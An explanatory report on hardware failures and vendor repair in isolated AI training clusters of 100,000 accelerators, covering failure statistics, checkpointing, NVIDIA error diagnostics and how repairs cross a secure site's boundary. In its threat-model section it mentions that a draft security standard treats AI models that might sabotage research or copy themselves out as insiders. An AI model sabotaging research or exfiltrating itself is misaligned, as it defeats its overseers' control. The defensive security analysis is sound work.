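# Hardware failure and vendor repair in isolated AI training clusters of 100,000 accelerators

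## The cluster, its replaceable parts and the boundary around it

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train an AI model. Nearly all of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for this work, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The largest clusters now hold 100,000 accelerators or more. Training produces the model weights, the numbers the model learns. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so security specialists have proposed training the most capable models at isolated sites, which have a controlled physical boundary and no connection between the training network and any outside network.

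In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, hardware breaks every day. Technicians remove the broken part, install another, and often return the old one to its vendor for replacement or credit. Each of these steps moves something across the cluster's boundary. The amount of traffic depends first on the cluster's components.

### From chip to building

An accelerator's package contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor. HBM supplies the processor with data at very high speed and loses its contents without power. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that HBM holds data, weights and intermediate results during training. Nobody can replace the memory on its own at the site, so a failure beyond repair means replacing the whole accelerator.

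One common server design puts eight accelerators in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory modules, network cards and drives. Rack-scale designs use flatter units called trays. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, for instance, holds 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs 12,500 eight-accelerator servers or about 1,390 NVL72 racks, plus more racks for storage and network switches. The racks occupy one or more large halls.

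Inside a server or rack, a short-range fabric such as NVIDIA's NVLink connects the accelerators. Between racks, traffic runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet, mostly on glass fibre. Each end of a fibre needs an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. Transceivers can outnumber accelerators several times over. A network with three tiers of switches, one port per accelerator and no bottleneck between tiers has about as many links at each tier as it has accelerators. For 100,000 accelerators, that makes about 300,000 links with 600,000 ends. Copper cables on short runs and modules that serve two ports reduce the number of transceivers below that.

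| Part | What it does | What comes out in a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Training arithmetic, with HBM in the same package | A plug-in module in some servers, a board or a whole tray in others |
| Memory module | Working memory for the server's ordinary processors | One module, unless the maker soldered the memory to the board |
| Network card | Connects the server to the cluster network | One card |
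| Optical transceiver | Converts between electrical signals and light | One module, usually with the power on |
| Drive | Stores data, logs and saved copies of the training run | One drive, often with the power on |
| Board | Carries processors and the controller for remote management | The board, or the whole server or tray |
| Power supply | Converts incoming power for the server or rack | One unit, often with the power on |

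The right-hand column describes the field-replaceable unit, the smallest assembly that a technician swaps on site. It can be much bigger than the part that failed, so one failed chip may mean replacing a tray full of working components.

Many of these parts also run firmware, low-level software stored on the part itself. Guo and Tomlinson list accelerators, network cards, storage controllers and the remote-management controller on the server board as examples. They warn that firmware runs with high privileges and can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that each card and switch, with its firmware, is one more thing an operator has to trust, and that buyers have little leverage over vendors because there are so few.

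### Why one fault can stop the whole job

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning that all the accelerators move through the work in lockstep. The training software gives each accelerator a share of the data, a slice of the model, or both. At every step the accelerators run their examples through the model and compute gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. They then exchange and combine the gradients over the network, an operation that engineers call an all-reduce. In the simplest case, with N copies of the model and a step size η:

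new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The next step begins only after every copy of the model has applied the same update. If one gradient never arrives, the sum is incomplete and training stalls. With N full copies, the software could in principle drop the missing term and continue with N − 1. But large models do not fit on one accelerator, so each copy is spread over many, and a dead accelerator leaves its copy without part of the model.

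The waiting processes typically time out and the job stops. The scheduler brings in a spare server, loads the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and repeats the work done since it was saved. With hourly checkpoints, each failure loses an average of half an hour of work on all 100,000 accelerators, or 50,000 accelerator-hours, not counting the restart. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of a single server can halt a run of several weeks.

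Software can reduce the disruption from a hardware failure. Storage systems can hide the loss of a disk, and with a technique that Guo and Tomlinson call dynamic replay, the surviving servers recompute only the missing part of a step. The job recovers faster, but the broken part is still in the rack. Checkpoints, which the run keeps saving to protect against hardware failure, also create a security risk. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, which the site exists to protect.

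### Interruptions, faults and replacements

People use "failure" loosely for three different events, and only one of them sends parts across the boundary.

An *interruption* is any event that stops a training job, including a software bug. A *hardware fault* is an error that engineers trace to a physical component. A *replacement* is the physical swap of one part for another. If an accelerator hits a memory error that it cannot correct, the job crashes, which is an interruption caused by a hardware fault. But many accelerators can substitute a spare row of memory for the bad one after a reset, and then no replacement is needed. Conversely, when a power supply dies in a server that has a spare one, a technician replaces it, but the job keeps running.

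The basic arithmetic is the same for each:

expected failures per day = number of parts × annualised failure rate / 365

The annualised failure rate is the share of a population of parts that would fail in a year at the observed rate. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a single accelerator would fail on average once a century, but 100,000 of them would produce 100,000 × 0.01 / 365 ≈ 2.7 failures a day, or about one every nine hours. The same rate across 600,000 transceivers gives about 16 failures a day. The cluster's total is the sum over every type of part, so a cheap part used in large numbers can account for most of the failures.

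That figure is an average. If failures occurred independently and at a constant rate, between 6% and 7% of days (e^(−2.7)) would have none, and about one day in 17 would have six or more. Real failures bunch together more than this, since a bad production batch or a cooling fault can affect many parts together. A site that staffs its repair desk for the average day will fall behind fairly often.

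The rate used in the formula must also count parts that leave the racks. An interruption rate would give the number of interruptions, which may be far higher or far lower than the number of those parts.

### What isolation protects, and from whom

The usual scale for rating the security of such a site comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) explained that a site at Security Level 1 can hold off amateurs, Level 3 deals with cybercrime groups and insiders, and Level 5 (SL5) is for a priority target of a nation state. RAND describes SL5 as a system that could plausibly "thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions".

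SL5 is a disputed goal. RAND judged it unachievable in 2024. Some of the experts its researchers interviewed thought the Level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow down the best attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated project page, acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for SL5 facilities, but these would run finished models rather than train them.

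For training, the most detailed public attempt is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that draws on AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. This adversary has years to spend on the target, a budget of up to $1 billion, and a state's infrastructure and decades of accumulated access. The draft also counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures specific to them.

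RAND's report deals only with the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the models, the research and software that would help a rival build similar ones, and the data that goes in and comes out. They also want to preserve integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Under these broader goals, a replacement part is a threat if it quietly spoils a training run, even if it can't be used to get the weights out. Slow repair is also a security loss because it reduces availability, so every hour that an inspection adds does some harm. RAND puts security well ahead of availability at SL5, to the point of forbidding staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production problem.

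In the draft's architecture, the training network has no external connection, and all of its hardware sits in "Red Zones", hardened rooms that follow US government standards for handling secret intelligence. Inside the network, the systems with direct access to the weights form smaller enclaves. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that extracting the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. At one megabit per second (an illustrative figure, since the draft sets none), a single terabyte would take about 93 days, and RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. The limit is a strong control against theft over the network, but it does not stop a technician from carrying out a drive. Under the draft, transfers above the limit also leave on encrypted physical media.

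### The three crossings

A repair can open the boundary in three ways.

A failed part that leaves the site has been in a room with the weights and may still hold data. Once it is in a courier's van or a repair depot, an attacker can work on it with laboratory equipment and no guards nearby. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes physical access to devices in other locations and defeating a device's own hardware protections.

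A new part arrives with its own firmware, from a supply chain that Guo and Tomlinson describe as concentrated and poorly secured. States are among those who try to plant backdoors in the servers, accelerators and network equipment it supplies. The SL5 draft has rules for testing and inspecting supplied hardware, but it does not address a spare that the cluster needs in service the same day.

*A person comes in.* A technician from the site or the vendor needs to touch the machines. RAND's list includes direct physical access, planting small devices, bribery, extortion and placing an agent in a job. Under the SL5 draft, a vendor's technician may enter a Red Zone only under continuous escort.

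Few repairs need all three at the same moment. A site's own technician can fit a spare from the storeroom and lock the old part in a cage, but the spare had to be brought in earlier, and old parts will have to leave once the cage is full. Repair differs from other openings in the boundary because it is routine. If a site replaced ten parts a day and its check on outgoing parts missed one in a thousand, it would miss between three and four a year, and an opponent may be able to wait years for one miss.

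Published guidance does not yet cover frequent hardware failure and secure repair together. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues partially supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls, covering only measures that take years to prepare. It adds nothing to the catalogue's chapters on maintenance and the handling of storage media, which bear most directly on repair. NIST's draft for AI data centres, SP 800-239, came out on 27 July 2026 and was open for comment until 25 September. In it, Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures "occur daily, sometimes hourly". They name supply-chain tampering and insiders as threats, but leave the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and personnel to separate work. Their advice on faults covers redundancy, monitoring, checkpoints and recovery, but not where the broken part goes. Some of the separate work is under way. For a workshop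 in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Tomlinson on a security standard framework for AI data centres, in the same session as Thiergart on SL5 and a RAND speaker on a standard for Level 3.

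## How often the hardware fails

The best public evidence on failures at this scale comes from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs and a short trial on 98,000. The trial was too short to measure a failure rate, so the failure data come from the smaller job. That job had 678 unexpected interruptions, an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, and still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

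| Cause of interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU processor | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
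| Drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Five smaller causes | 20 | 2.9% |

PCIe connects the processors in a server to its GPUs, drives and network cards. A communication timeout means some GPUs waited too long for data from others, whatever the cause.

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The rows attributable to a physical part total only 443 interruptions, or 65%, even with silent data corruption included. To reach 78%, they must also have counted some ambiguous rows, perhaps timeouts or reboots, but they do not list which.

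In Meta's earlier runs, faults in the GPU's processor were the top cause of interruptions. They fell to fourth after engineers fixed particular failure modes and began aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs, and HBM became the top cause. Some hardware interruptions didn't involve a worn-out part, such as when a firmware bug put drives into read-only mode.

### Twenty-nine a day or eighty

A 100,000-GPU cluster has 12,500 eight-GPU servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues justify a new training method by citing one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day. They do not explain the gap. Their introduction calls the 18-minute figure an estimate from their studies, but they later attribute it to production data.

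An older Meta study may be the source. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two research clusters for 11 months, one with 16,000 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs and one with 8,000. Among jobs on more than 128 GPUs, they found 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller. They projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 0.23 hours. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, the projection becomes

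0.23 hours × 131,072 / 100,000 ≈ 0.30 hours ≈ 18 minutes.

The match is close, but Salpekar and colleagues do not say they took the number from there. If they did, 80 a day describes an older generation of chips in a mixed research cluster. Their own large training job failed much less often.

The time that the 32,000-GPU job lost to failures also supports the lower rate. It lost 3% to 5% of its time, or 43 to 72 minutes a day. At the lower rate it would have stopped about nine times a day, for five to eight minutes each time. At the higher rate it would have stopped about 26 times, for two or three minutes each, which seems too short given how long the team says restarts take. So 29 failures a day looks like the better estimate for a well-run cluster of 100,000 accelerators, though a system spread over several buildings may fail more often per server than one a third of its size.

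### Other clusters

Before these figures appeared, most discussions relied on Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 H100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 78% of which Meta attributed to hardware. OPT, an earlier Meta model, had far more interruptions per GPU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 in two weeks on 992 A100s, the generation before the H100.

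Data on newer chips are scarce. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of NVIDIA's B200s, the generation after the H100, in 63 servers. Over 55 days the operators recorded 17 failures, ten of them with an error code from the GPU. That is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, the 17 failures are compatible with about 36 to 98 a day.

ByteDance has published data on its whole training platform and on two individual jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 jobs over three months. Calculating a failure rate from that total would require the size of the fleet, and most entries do not identify a broken part. There were 19,968 errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but only 188 GPU memory errors, 76 unavailable GPUs and 47 disk faults. An error that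 looks like bad memory may also be a programming mistake. In one month of large jobs, the team traced 62 illegal memory accesses and blamed user code for 41.

Two jobs on the platform each used 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation. One ran for three months and had 155 incidents, and the other ran for a month and had 94. These counts exclude restarts that engineers chose to make, but include some incidents that the team resolved by undoing a code change. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mistakenly presents the whole platform's 38,236 explicit failures as if they had all happened in one of these jobs, which would mean over 4,000 failures a day at 100,000 GPUs.

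*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counts GPU errors on Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Its counts of memory errors belong in the comparison, though an error is not quite the same as an interrupted training run.

All the records scale to 100,000 GPUs with the same sum: events ÷ days ÷ GPUs × 100,000.

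| Record | Hardware and period | What the record counts | Per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU job | 32,000 GPUs, about 74 days (implied) | 678 interruptions | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 18-minute figure | Source unclear | Failures | 80 |
| Llama 3, in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 419 interruptions | 47 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 16,000 A100s, 11 months | Infrastructure failures in larger jobs | 81 |
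| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 8,000 A100s, 11 months | Infrastructure failures in larger jobs | 29 |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs, about 90 days | 155 incidents | 18 |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 9,600 GPUs, about 30 days | 94 incidents | 33 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s, 55 days | 17 failures | 61 |
| Cui and colleagues, newer GPUs | 608 H100s, 146 days | 24 uncorrectable memory errors | 27 |
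| Cui and colleagues, older GPUs | 448 A100s, 895 days | 34 uncorrectable memory errors | 8 |
| OPT, in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 992 A100s, two weeks | More than 40 interruptions | More than 285 |

Scaling up this way assumes that doubling the number of GPUs doubles the failure rate. Kokolis and colleagues checked this assumption against real jobs and found that it held well from 32 GPUs to about 4,000, so applying it to larger numbers is an extrapolation.

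Apart from OPT, the recorded rates of job interruptions range from 18 to 81 a day, which is decent agreement given how differently people count them. Across Meta's three large training runs, the rate fell from more than 285 a day for OPT to 47 for Llama 3 and 29 for the newest job. The hardware, software and staff all changed between those runs, so the decline has no single obvious cause.

Monthly failure rates can be far from the average. On the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. At 100,000 GPUs, that would be 31 to 219 failures a day. A driver bug caused one peak, and a few servers with bad network links caused another. The measured rate also tended to rise when the operators added a new health check, because they could now detect a problem that had probably already existed.

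It is unclear how many of these interruptions lead to a repair. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures showing that training could restart on the same hardware, with no reset or replacement, after 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and after 73% in a study on 256 GPUs. These rates differ too much to use a single factor to convert interruptions into broken parts.

### How much training time the failures cost

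Whether failures at this rate threaten large training runs is a matter of some disagreement. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that they do not. The research institute starts from Llama 3's record, which works out at one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. It then estimates the share of time lost as

L = c/t + gλt/2

where c is the time needed to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate of each GPU. Saving more often costs more time in saving, but less work is lost when something breaks. The best interval is t = √(2c/(gλ)). With Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would save every minute and a half or so and lose just over 5% of its time.

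Epoch AI estimates that a cluster would need around 70 million GPUs before it spent more time managing failures than training. Keeping checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs would raise that threshold to about 560 million.

The formula has no term for the restart, although Epoch AI lists recovery among the losses from a failure. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes, even after a lot of engineering work. They calculate that if a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes ten, the job trains for the other eight, or 44% of the time. Their calculation leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work, which the formula includes.

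At Epoch AI's failure rate, a cluster would lose 33% of its time if each failure required a ten-minute restart, more than six times the loss Epoch AI's formula predicts. Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Epoch AI's calculation doesn't account for the combination of more failures and longer restarts.

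Meta's approach avoids restarting the whole training job after a failure. In its trial, the 98,000 GPUs formed 12 groups across four buildings, and each group held a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops training. The other 11 detect the loss, repeat the failed step without that group and continue. The affected group gets a replacement server, loads the current state from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero for one step. It then has the same weights as the others and resumes normal training.

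With this method, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that effective training time rises from 44% to 80%. They assume that training stops completely for three minutes and continues on 11 groups for the other seven minutes of the repair:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

The trial did slightly worse than that. Training stalled for about three minutes when a group was dropped and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The team later made two fixes that should halve the three-minute stall, but had not yet repeated the test. With the stalls as measured, the same calculation gives about 72%. Smaller experiments on 256 GPUs found no lasting harm to the model from groups leaving and rejoining.

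This calculation depends on the disputed failure rate. At 29 interruptions a day instead of 80, the old method would reach 80% and the new one about 93%. Failures would still be a substantial problem, but a much smaller one than the 44% figure suggests. Other software could reduce the losses further. In simulation, Kim and colleagues kept a 131,072-GPU cluster productive over 95% of the time with a failure every ten minutes, as long as the hardware was still usable.

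Epoch AI is therefore probably right that failures set no hard limit on the size of a training run, though Meta's figures show that avoiding such a limit takes serious engineering.

### Faults in the accelerators themselves

Meta's report on Llama 3 counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from HBM. Together they give an annualised rate of

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%,

or about 25 a day at 100,000 GPUs. There is a small inconsistency in the original data. The report gives the 148 as 30.1% of the interruptions, the share that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also quotes, but 30.1% of 419 is 126. Using 126 lowers the result to about 8% a year and 22 a day.

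Meta's newer job did considerably better, although the calculation needs an extra step because Salpekar and colleagues do not give its length. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, a job on 4,000 servers would have 9.2 a day, so 678 interruptions would take about 74 days. HBM and processor faults account for 205 of them:

205 / 32,000 × 365 / 74 ≈ 3.2%,

or about nine a day at 100,000 GPUs.

That figure assumes eight GPUs per server, one faulty GPU per interruption, and an average rate that applies to the same period as the table of causes. It also excludes the PCIe row, which combines GPU and drive problems. Counting every PCIe interruption as a GPU fault, along with a few minor GPU faults, would give a rate of about 5% a year. If the 18-minute figure were correct instead, the same 205 faults would amount to about 24 a day, almost the same as for Llama 3.

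These are still counts of faults, and one bad GPU can cause several before someone removes it. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

Cui and colleagues also report how many GPUs Delta's operators replaced, which is unusual. The operators replaced four of the 448 A100s in 895 days because they would no longer start, and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors that the chips could not repair. The annual replacement rates are about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s, or about one and two GPUs a day in a cluster of 100,000. The H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors over the same 146 days, or 12 for every replacement. The chips' built-in protections, such as spare rows of memory, limited the damage in 92% of cases.

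Delta's rates are a poor basis for planning a training cluster. Chance alone could produce its two replacements from a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 3% a year. Delta also had a lighter workload than a training cluster would. Its GPUs were busy about half the time or less, and about three quarters of its jobs used a single GPU. Kokolis and colleagues found that the larger of Meta's research clusters swapped its GPUs at about three times the rate of the smaller one, and they suspect heavier workloads were part of the reason.

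Based on these records, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could have between nine and 25 accelerator faults a day. Fewer accelerators would need replacing, perhaps far fewer, but the public data do not show exactly how many.

### New chips and old chips

Hardware tends to fail most often when it is new and when it is old. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of permanent faults in chips. Some chips have defects that the factory's tests miss and that show up only in use. Others have a weak spot that fails under stress in the first months. Ageing causes the rest, as electrical stress slowly degrades transistors and wiring.

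Epoch AI says failure rates are hard to compare because of the early period of a machine's life, and it prefers Meta's data because it believes those GPUs were past that stage. On Delta's H100s, eight attempts to swap in a spare row of memory failed, all early in the machines' life. A new cluster would start in this early period, and a site that fills its halls over many months would have some accelerators in it for much of that time. Its failure rate in the first year could easily be higher than those above.

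A new generation of chips can fix old weaknesses and introduce others. On Delta, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the A100. Most of the increase came from the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes against 40, because the error rate per gigabyte rose by only about a third. The number of spare memory rows did not increase. Some other problems nearly vanished. Errors in a small management processor on the chip fell from 3,857 on the A100s to three on the H100s, and errors in the links between GPUs fell from 1,922 to none. The H100s had run for a much shorter time, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

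Lablup's small cluster of B200s, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each, gives no sign that memory errors grow with memory capacity. At the H100's error rate per gigabyte, the cluster would have had about 15 uncorrectable errors in 55 days, but Lablup recorded only two memory failures. The comparison is loose because Lablup listed failures that operators noticed and may have left out errors that the chips handled on their own. The cluster's most common failure was in the links between GPUs, which had caused no trouble on Delta's H100s.

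Two accounts of how long accelerators last differ widely. According to an anonymous claim, GPUs in data centres last one to three years, but Google has said that some of its TPUs are still in full use after seven or eight.

Delta's A100s provide a direct test of the claim because they had been running for almost two and a half years. If the average life were three years and failures came at a steady rate, more than half of the 448 GPUs would have failed by then. The operators had replaced four. Those GPUs ran at about half load, but heavier use would have to multiply failures by around 60 to match a three-year average life. Across 100,000 accelerators, an average life of three years would mean 91 failures a day, and one year would mean 274. Both figures are well above even the rate of faults in Llama 3's training, and most of those faults probably did not kill the chip.

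Google's account also has weaknesses. It concerns a different kind of chip, Google has an interest in showing that its chips last, and it covers only chips still in service. Old TPUs can be fully busy even if many others from the same batch were scrapped long ago. Still, the account is hard to reconcile with a physical limit of three years.

The short lifespan makes more sense as a commercial estimate. Owners may well retire working chips after a few years because newer ones do more for the same electricity. An isolated site would then have to handle a very large number of used accelerators at once, but this would be planned and would not add to the daily faults.

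### Silent data corruption

The figures so far count only detected faults. Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, often goes unnoticed for some time. In synchronous training, the wrong result enters the shared gradient and spreads to every copy of the model.

Tyagi and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 GPUs. If the rate rises in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about five a week. The paper also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training, but that rate can't be scaled to 100,000 accelerators without knowing how many chips Google used.

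In Meta's newer job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, equivalent to about 11 a week at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, equivalent to about two bad servers a week at that scale, or around 100 a year. Each of the seven stopped the job about five times on average, so one undetected bad server can cause several interruptions.

In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model jumped by more than ten million. The team used the parameters' position in the model to trace them to the server that held them. Some investigations like this took several days.

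Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the H100's circuits and injected the resulting numerical errors into 7,664 training runs. Rare errors mostly did little harm, but faults in certain parts of the chip, or with certain number formats, could make training collapse even at moderate error rates.

These counts all omit corruption that never causes a visible problem, so the true rate must be higher. If ordinary defects cause a hundred or so servers a year to miscalculate silently, one more with a part altered by a saboteur would not stand out by its symptoms.

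## How a faulty part is identified, and what the logs reveal

When a training job stops, the operator has to find out whether a part is broken and, if so, which one. On NVIDIA hardware, the search usually starts with an Xid, a numbered error message that the GPU's driver writes to the server's system log. Each message contains the GPU's address, the error number and a short description, such as "GPU has fallen off the bus" for Xid 79.

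### From error code to verdict

In its *GPU Debug Guidelines*, NVIDIA (2026) recommends a response to each of the common codes, including these:

| Xid | Meaning | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Exception in the GPU's processing engine | Run diagnostics; if the hardware passes, debug the program |
| 48 | Memory error that the GPU cannot correct | Reset the GPU if Xid 63 or 64 follows; otherwise run the field diagnostic |
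| 63 | The GPU has recorded a memory repair | Reset it at a convenient time |
| 64 | The GPU failed to record a memory repair | Reboot the server at once |
| 74 | Error on a link between GPUs | Check the connection; run diagnostics if the errors continue |
| 79 | The server can no longer reach the GPU | Take the server out of service and report the fault |

Suppose a GPU hits a memory error that it can't correct, and the driver logs Xid 48 followed by Xid 63. The operator drains the server by giving it no new work and waiting for any remaining jobs to finish. In a large synchronous run, the job has already crashed, so there is nothing to wait for. The operator then resets the GPU, which puts the memory repair into effect, and the server can go back to work without anyone opening the case.

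Other errors need more testing. For Xid 13, the operator runs the general diagnostics in NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, whose long version takes about 30 minutes. Dell warns on its PowerEdge support page that this tool can miss errors that occur only under particular workloads or after a long time.

The last test is NVIDIA's field diagnostic, which determines whether a GPU qualifies for return. It checks the GPU's arithmetic, data transfers and all the memory that programs can use, and reports pass, fail or retest. According to Exxact's *HGX2 Field Diagnostics Tool*, a server builder's guide for an older NVIDIA system, the full test can take about five and a half hours.

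A single error code is often not enough to choose a response. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* has rules for combinations of codes, which the operator checks in order of priority until one fits. The public catalogue covers only the actions available to customers who rent GPUs from a cloud provider, and some entries end with an instruction to contact support. An isolated site is its own provider, so it would need fuller guidance from the vendor in advance.

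Some faults produce no Xid. On the larger of Meta's two research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that 57% of PCIe failures occurred without the Xid that should accompany them. Meta therefore runs overlapping health checks on every server every five minutes. If a check finds a serious problem, such as an unreachable GPU, the server is removed immediately and its jobs restart elsewhere. If the problem is milder, the server finishes its current job before it is removed.

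### Repairs inside the chip

The memory repair in the example above is called row remapping. A GPU's memory is divided into banks, and each bank into rows. Error-correcting codes let the GPU fix a single flipped bit as it reads the data, so the program keeps running. Crusoe's *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping* explains that the GPU can detect a double-bit error but can't correct it, so the program usually crashes.

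The GPU takes a bad memory row out of use by redirecting its address to one of the spare rows built into each bank. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a limit of 512 remaps per GPU. Each remap takes effect at the next reset and is permanent. Correctable errors can also use up spare rows, but if a bank has none left, an uncorrectable error can take over a spare row already used for a correctable one.

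The GPU sets a failure flag when it can no longer repair itself this way. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, that happens when an uncorrectable error calls for a remap and any of these conditions holds:

- the bank already has eight rows remapped for uncorrectable errors
- the GPU has already remapped that row once
- the GPU has reached 512 remaps in total.

A bank can therefore tolerate eight bad rows, and the ninth sets the flag. A bad spare row can set the flag much earlier. The GPU qualifies for return once the field diagnostic confirms the flag.

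Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel if they have a spare. A channel is one of several parallel connections between the memory and the processor, and each serves many banks. After two remaps in one bank, the GPU tries to switch to the spare channel at the next uncorrectable error there. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* says that if this works, the driver logs Xid 160 and the server then needs a reboot. The same method can replace a faulty slice of the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory on the processor chip. Without a spare channel, the GPU keeps remapping rows until it sets the failure flag.

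On certain GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the diagnostics run before a return can also repair the fault. They permanently disable a faulty channel by blowing tiny fuses in the chip, and the GPU continues to work. NVIDIA introduced this partly to avoid unnecessary returns, but doesn't state in its advisory how many it avoids. The repair also changes the measurements that the GPU reports in attestation, the signed check of its identity and firmware. Some older drivers reject the new measurements, so a successfully repaired GPU can appear to have been tampered with.

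The processor chip's own memory has separate return thresholds, which depend on its error protection. If it has only parity protection, which detects errors but can't correct them, a GPU qualifies for return after more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in one bank of addresses. If the chip can correct single-bit errors, the threshold is more than two. The lower threshold makes sense because an uncorrectable error then requires at least two bad bits, which is stronger evidence of a real defect.

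With these repairs, technicians pull far fewer parts, which helps explain why Delta's H100s had 12 uncorrectable memory errors for every GPU replaced. Blackwell's spare channels may improve that ratio.

An operator can also remove a GPU that NVIDIA would still consider usable. A bank with seven remapped rows is within NVIDIA's policy, but the next error there would stop the whole training run again. A site that removes suspect GPUs as aggressively as Meta does will accumulate parts that the vendor may not agree to replace.

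### Faults that hide in the crowd

When a synchronous job stalls, healthy servers report the same timeout as the faulty one. Kokolis and colleagues warn that the cause may be a broken network link, a crashed program, or a server that is still loading data.

Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that finds the communication operation blocking a job by tracing which operations are waiting for others. Within that operation, it looks for a GPU that never joined, or that joined and made no progress. The analysis takes less than five seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs.

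To test the tool, the team injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the remaining 33 or so, it produced a short list that included the right server. In most of those cases it couldn't distinguish a faulty sender from a faulty receiver, so a technician might pull a healthy part. All the injected failures made the job hang, so the result doesn't extend to other kinds of fault. The test jobs were also far smaller than a run on 100,000 GPUs.

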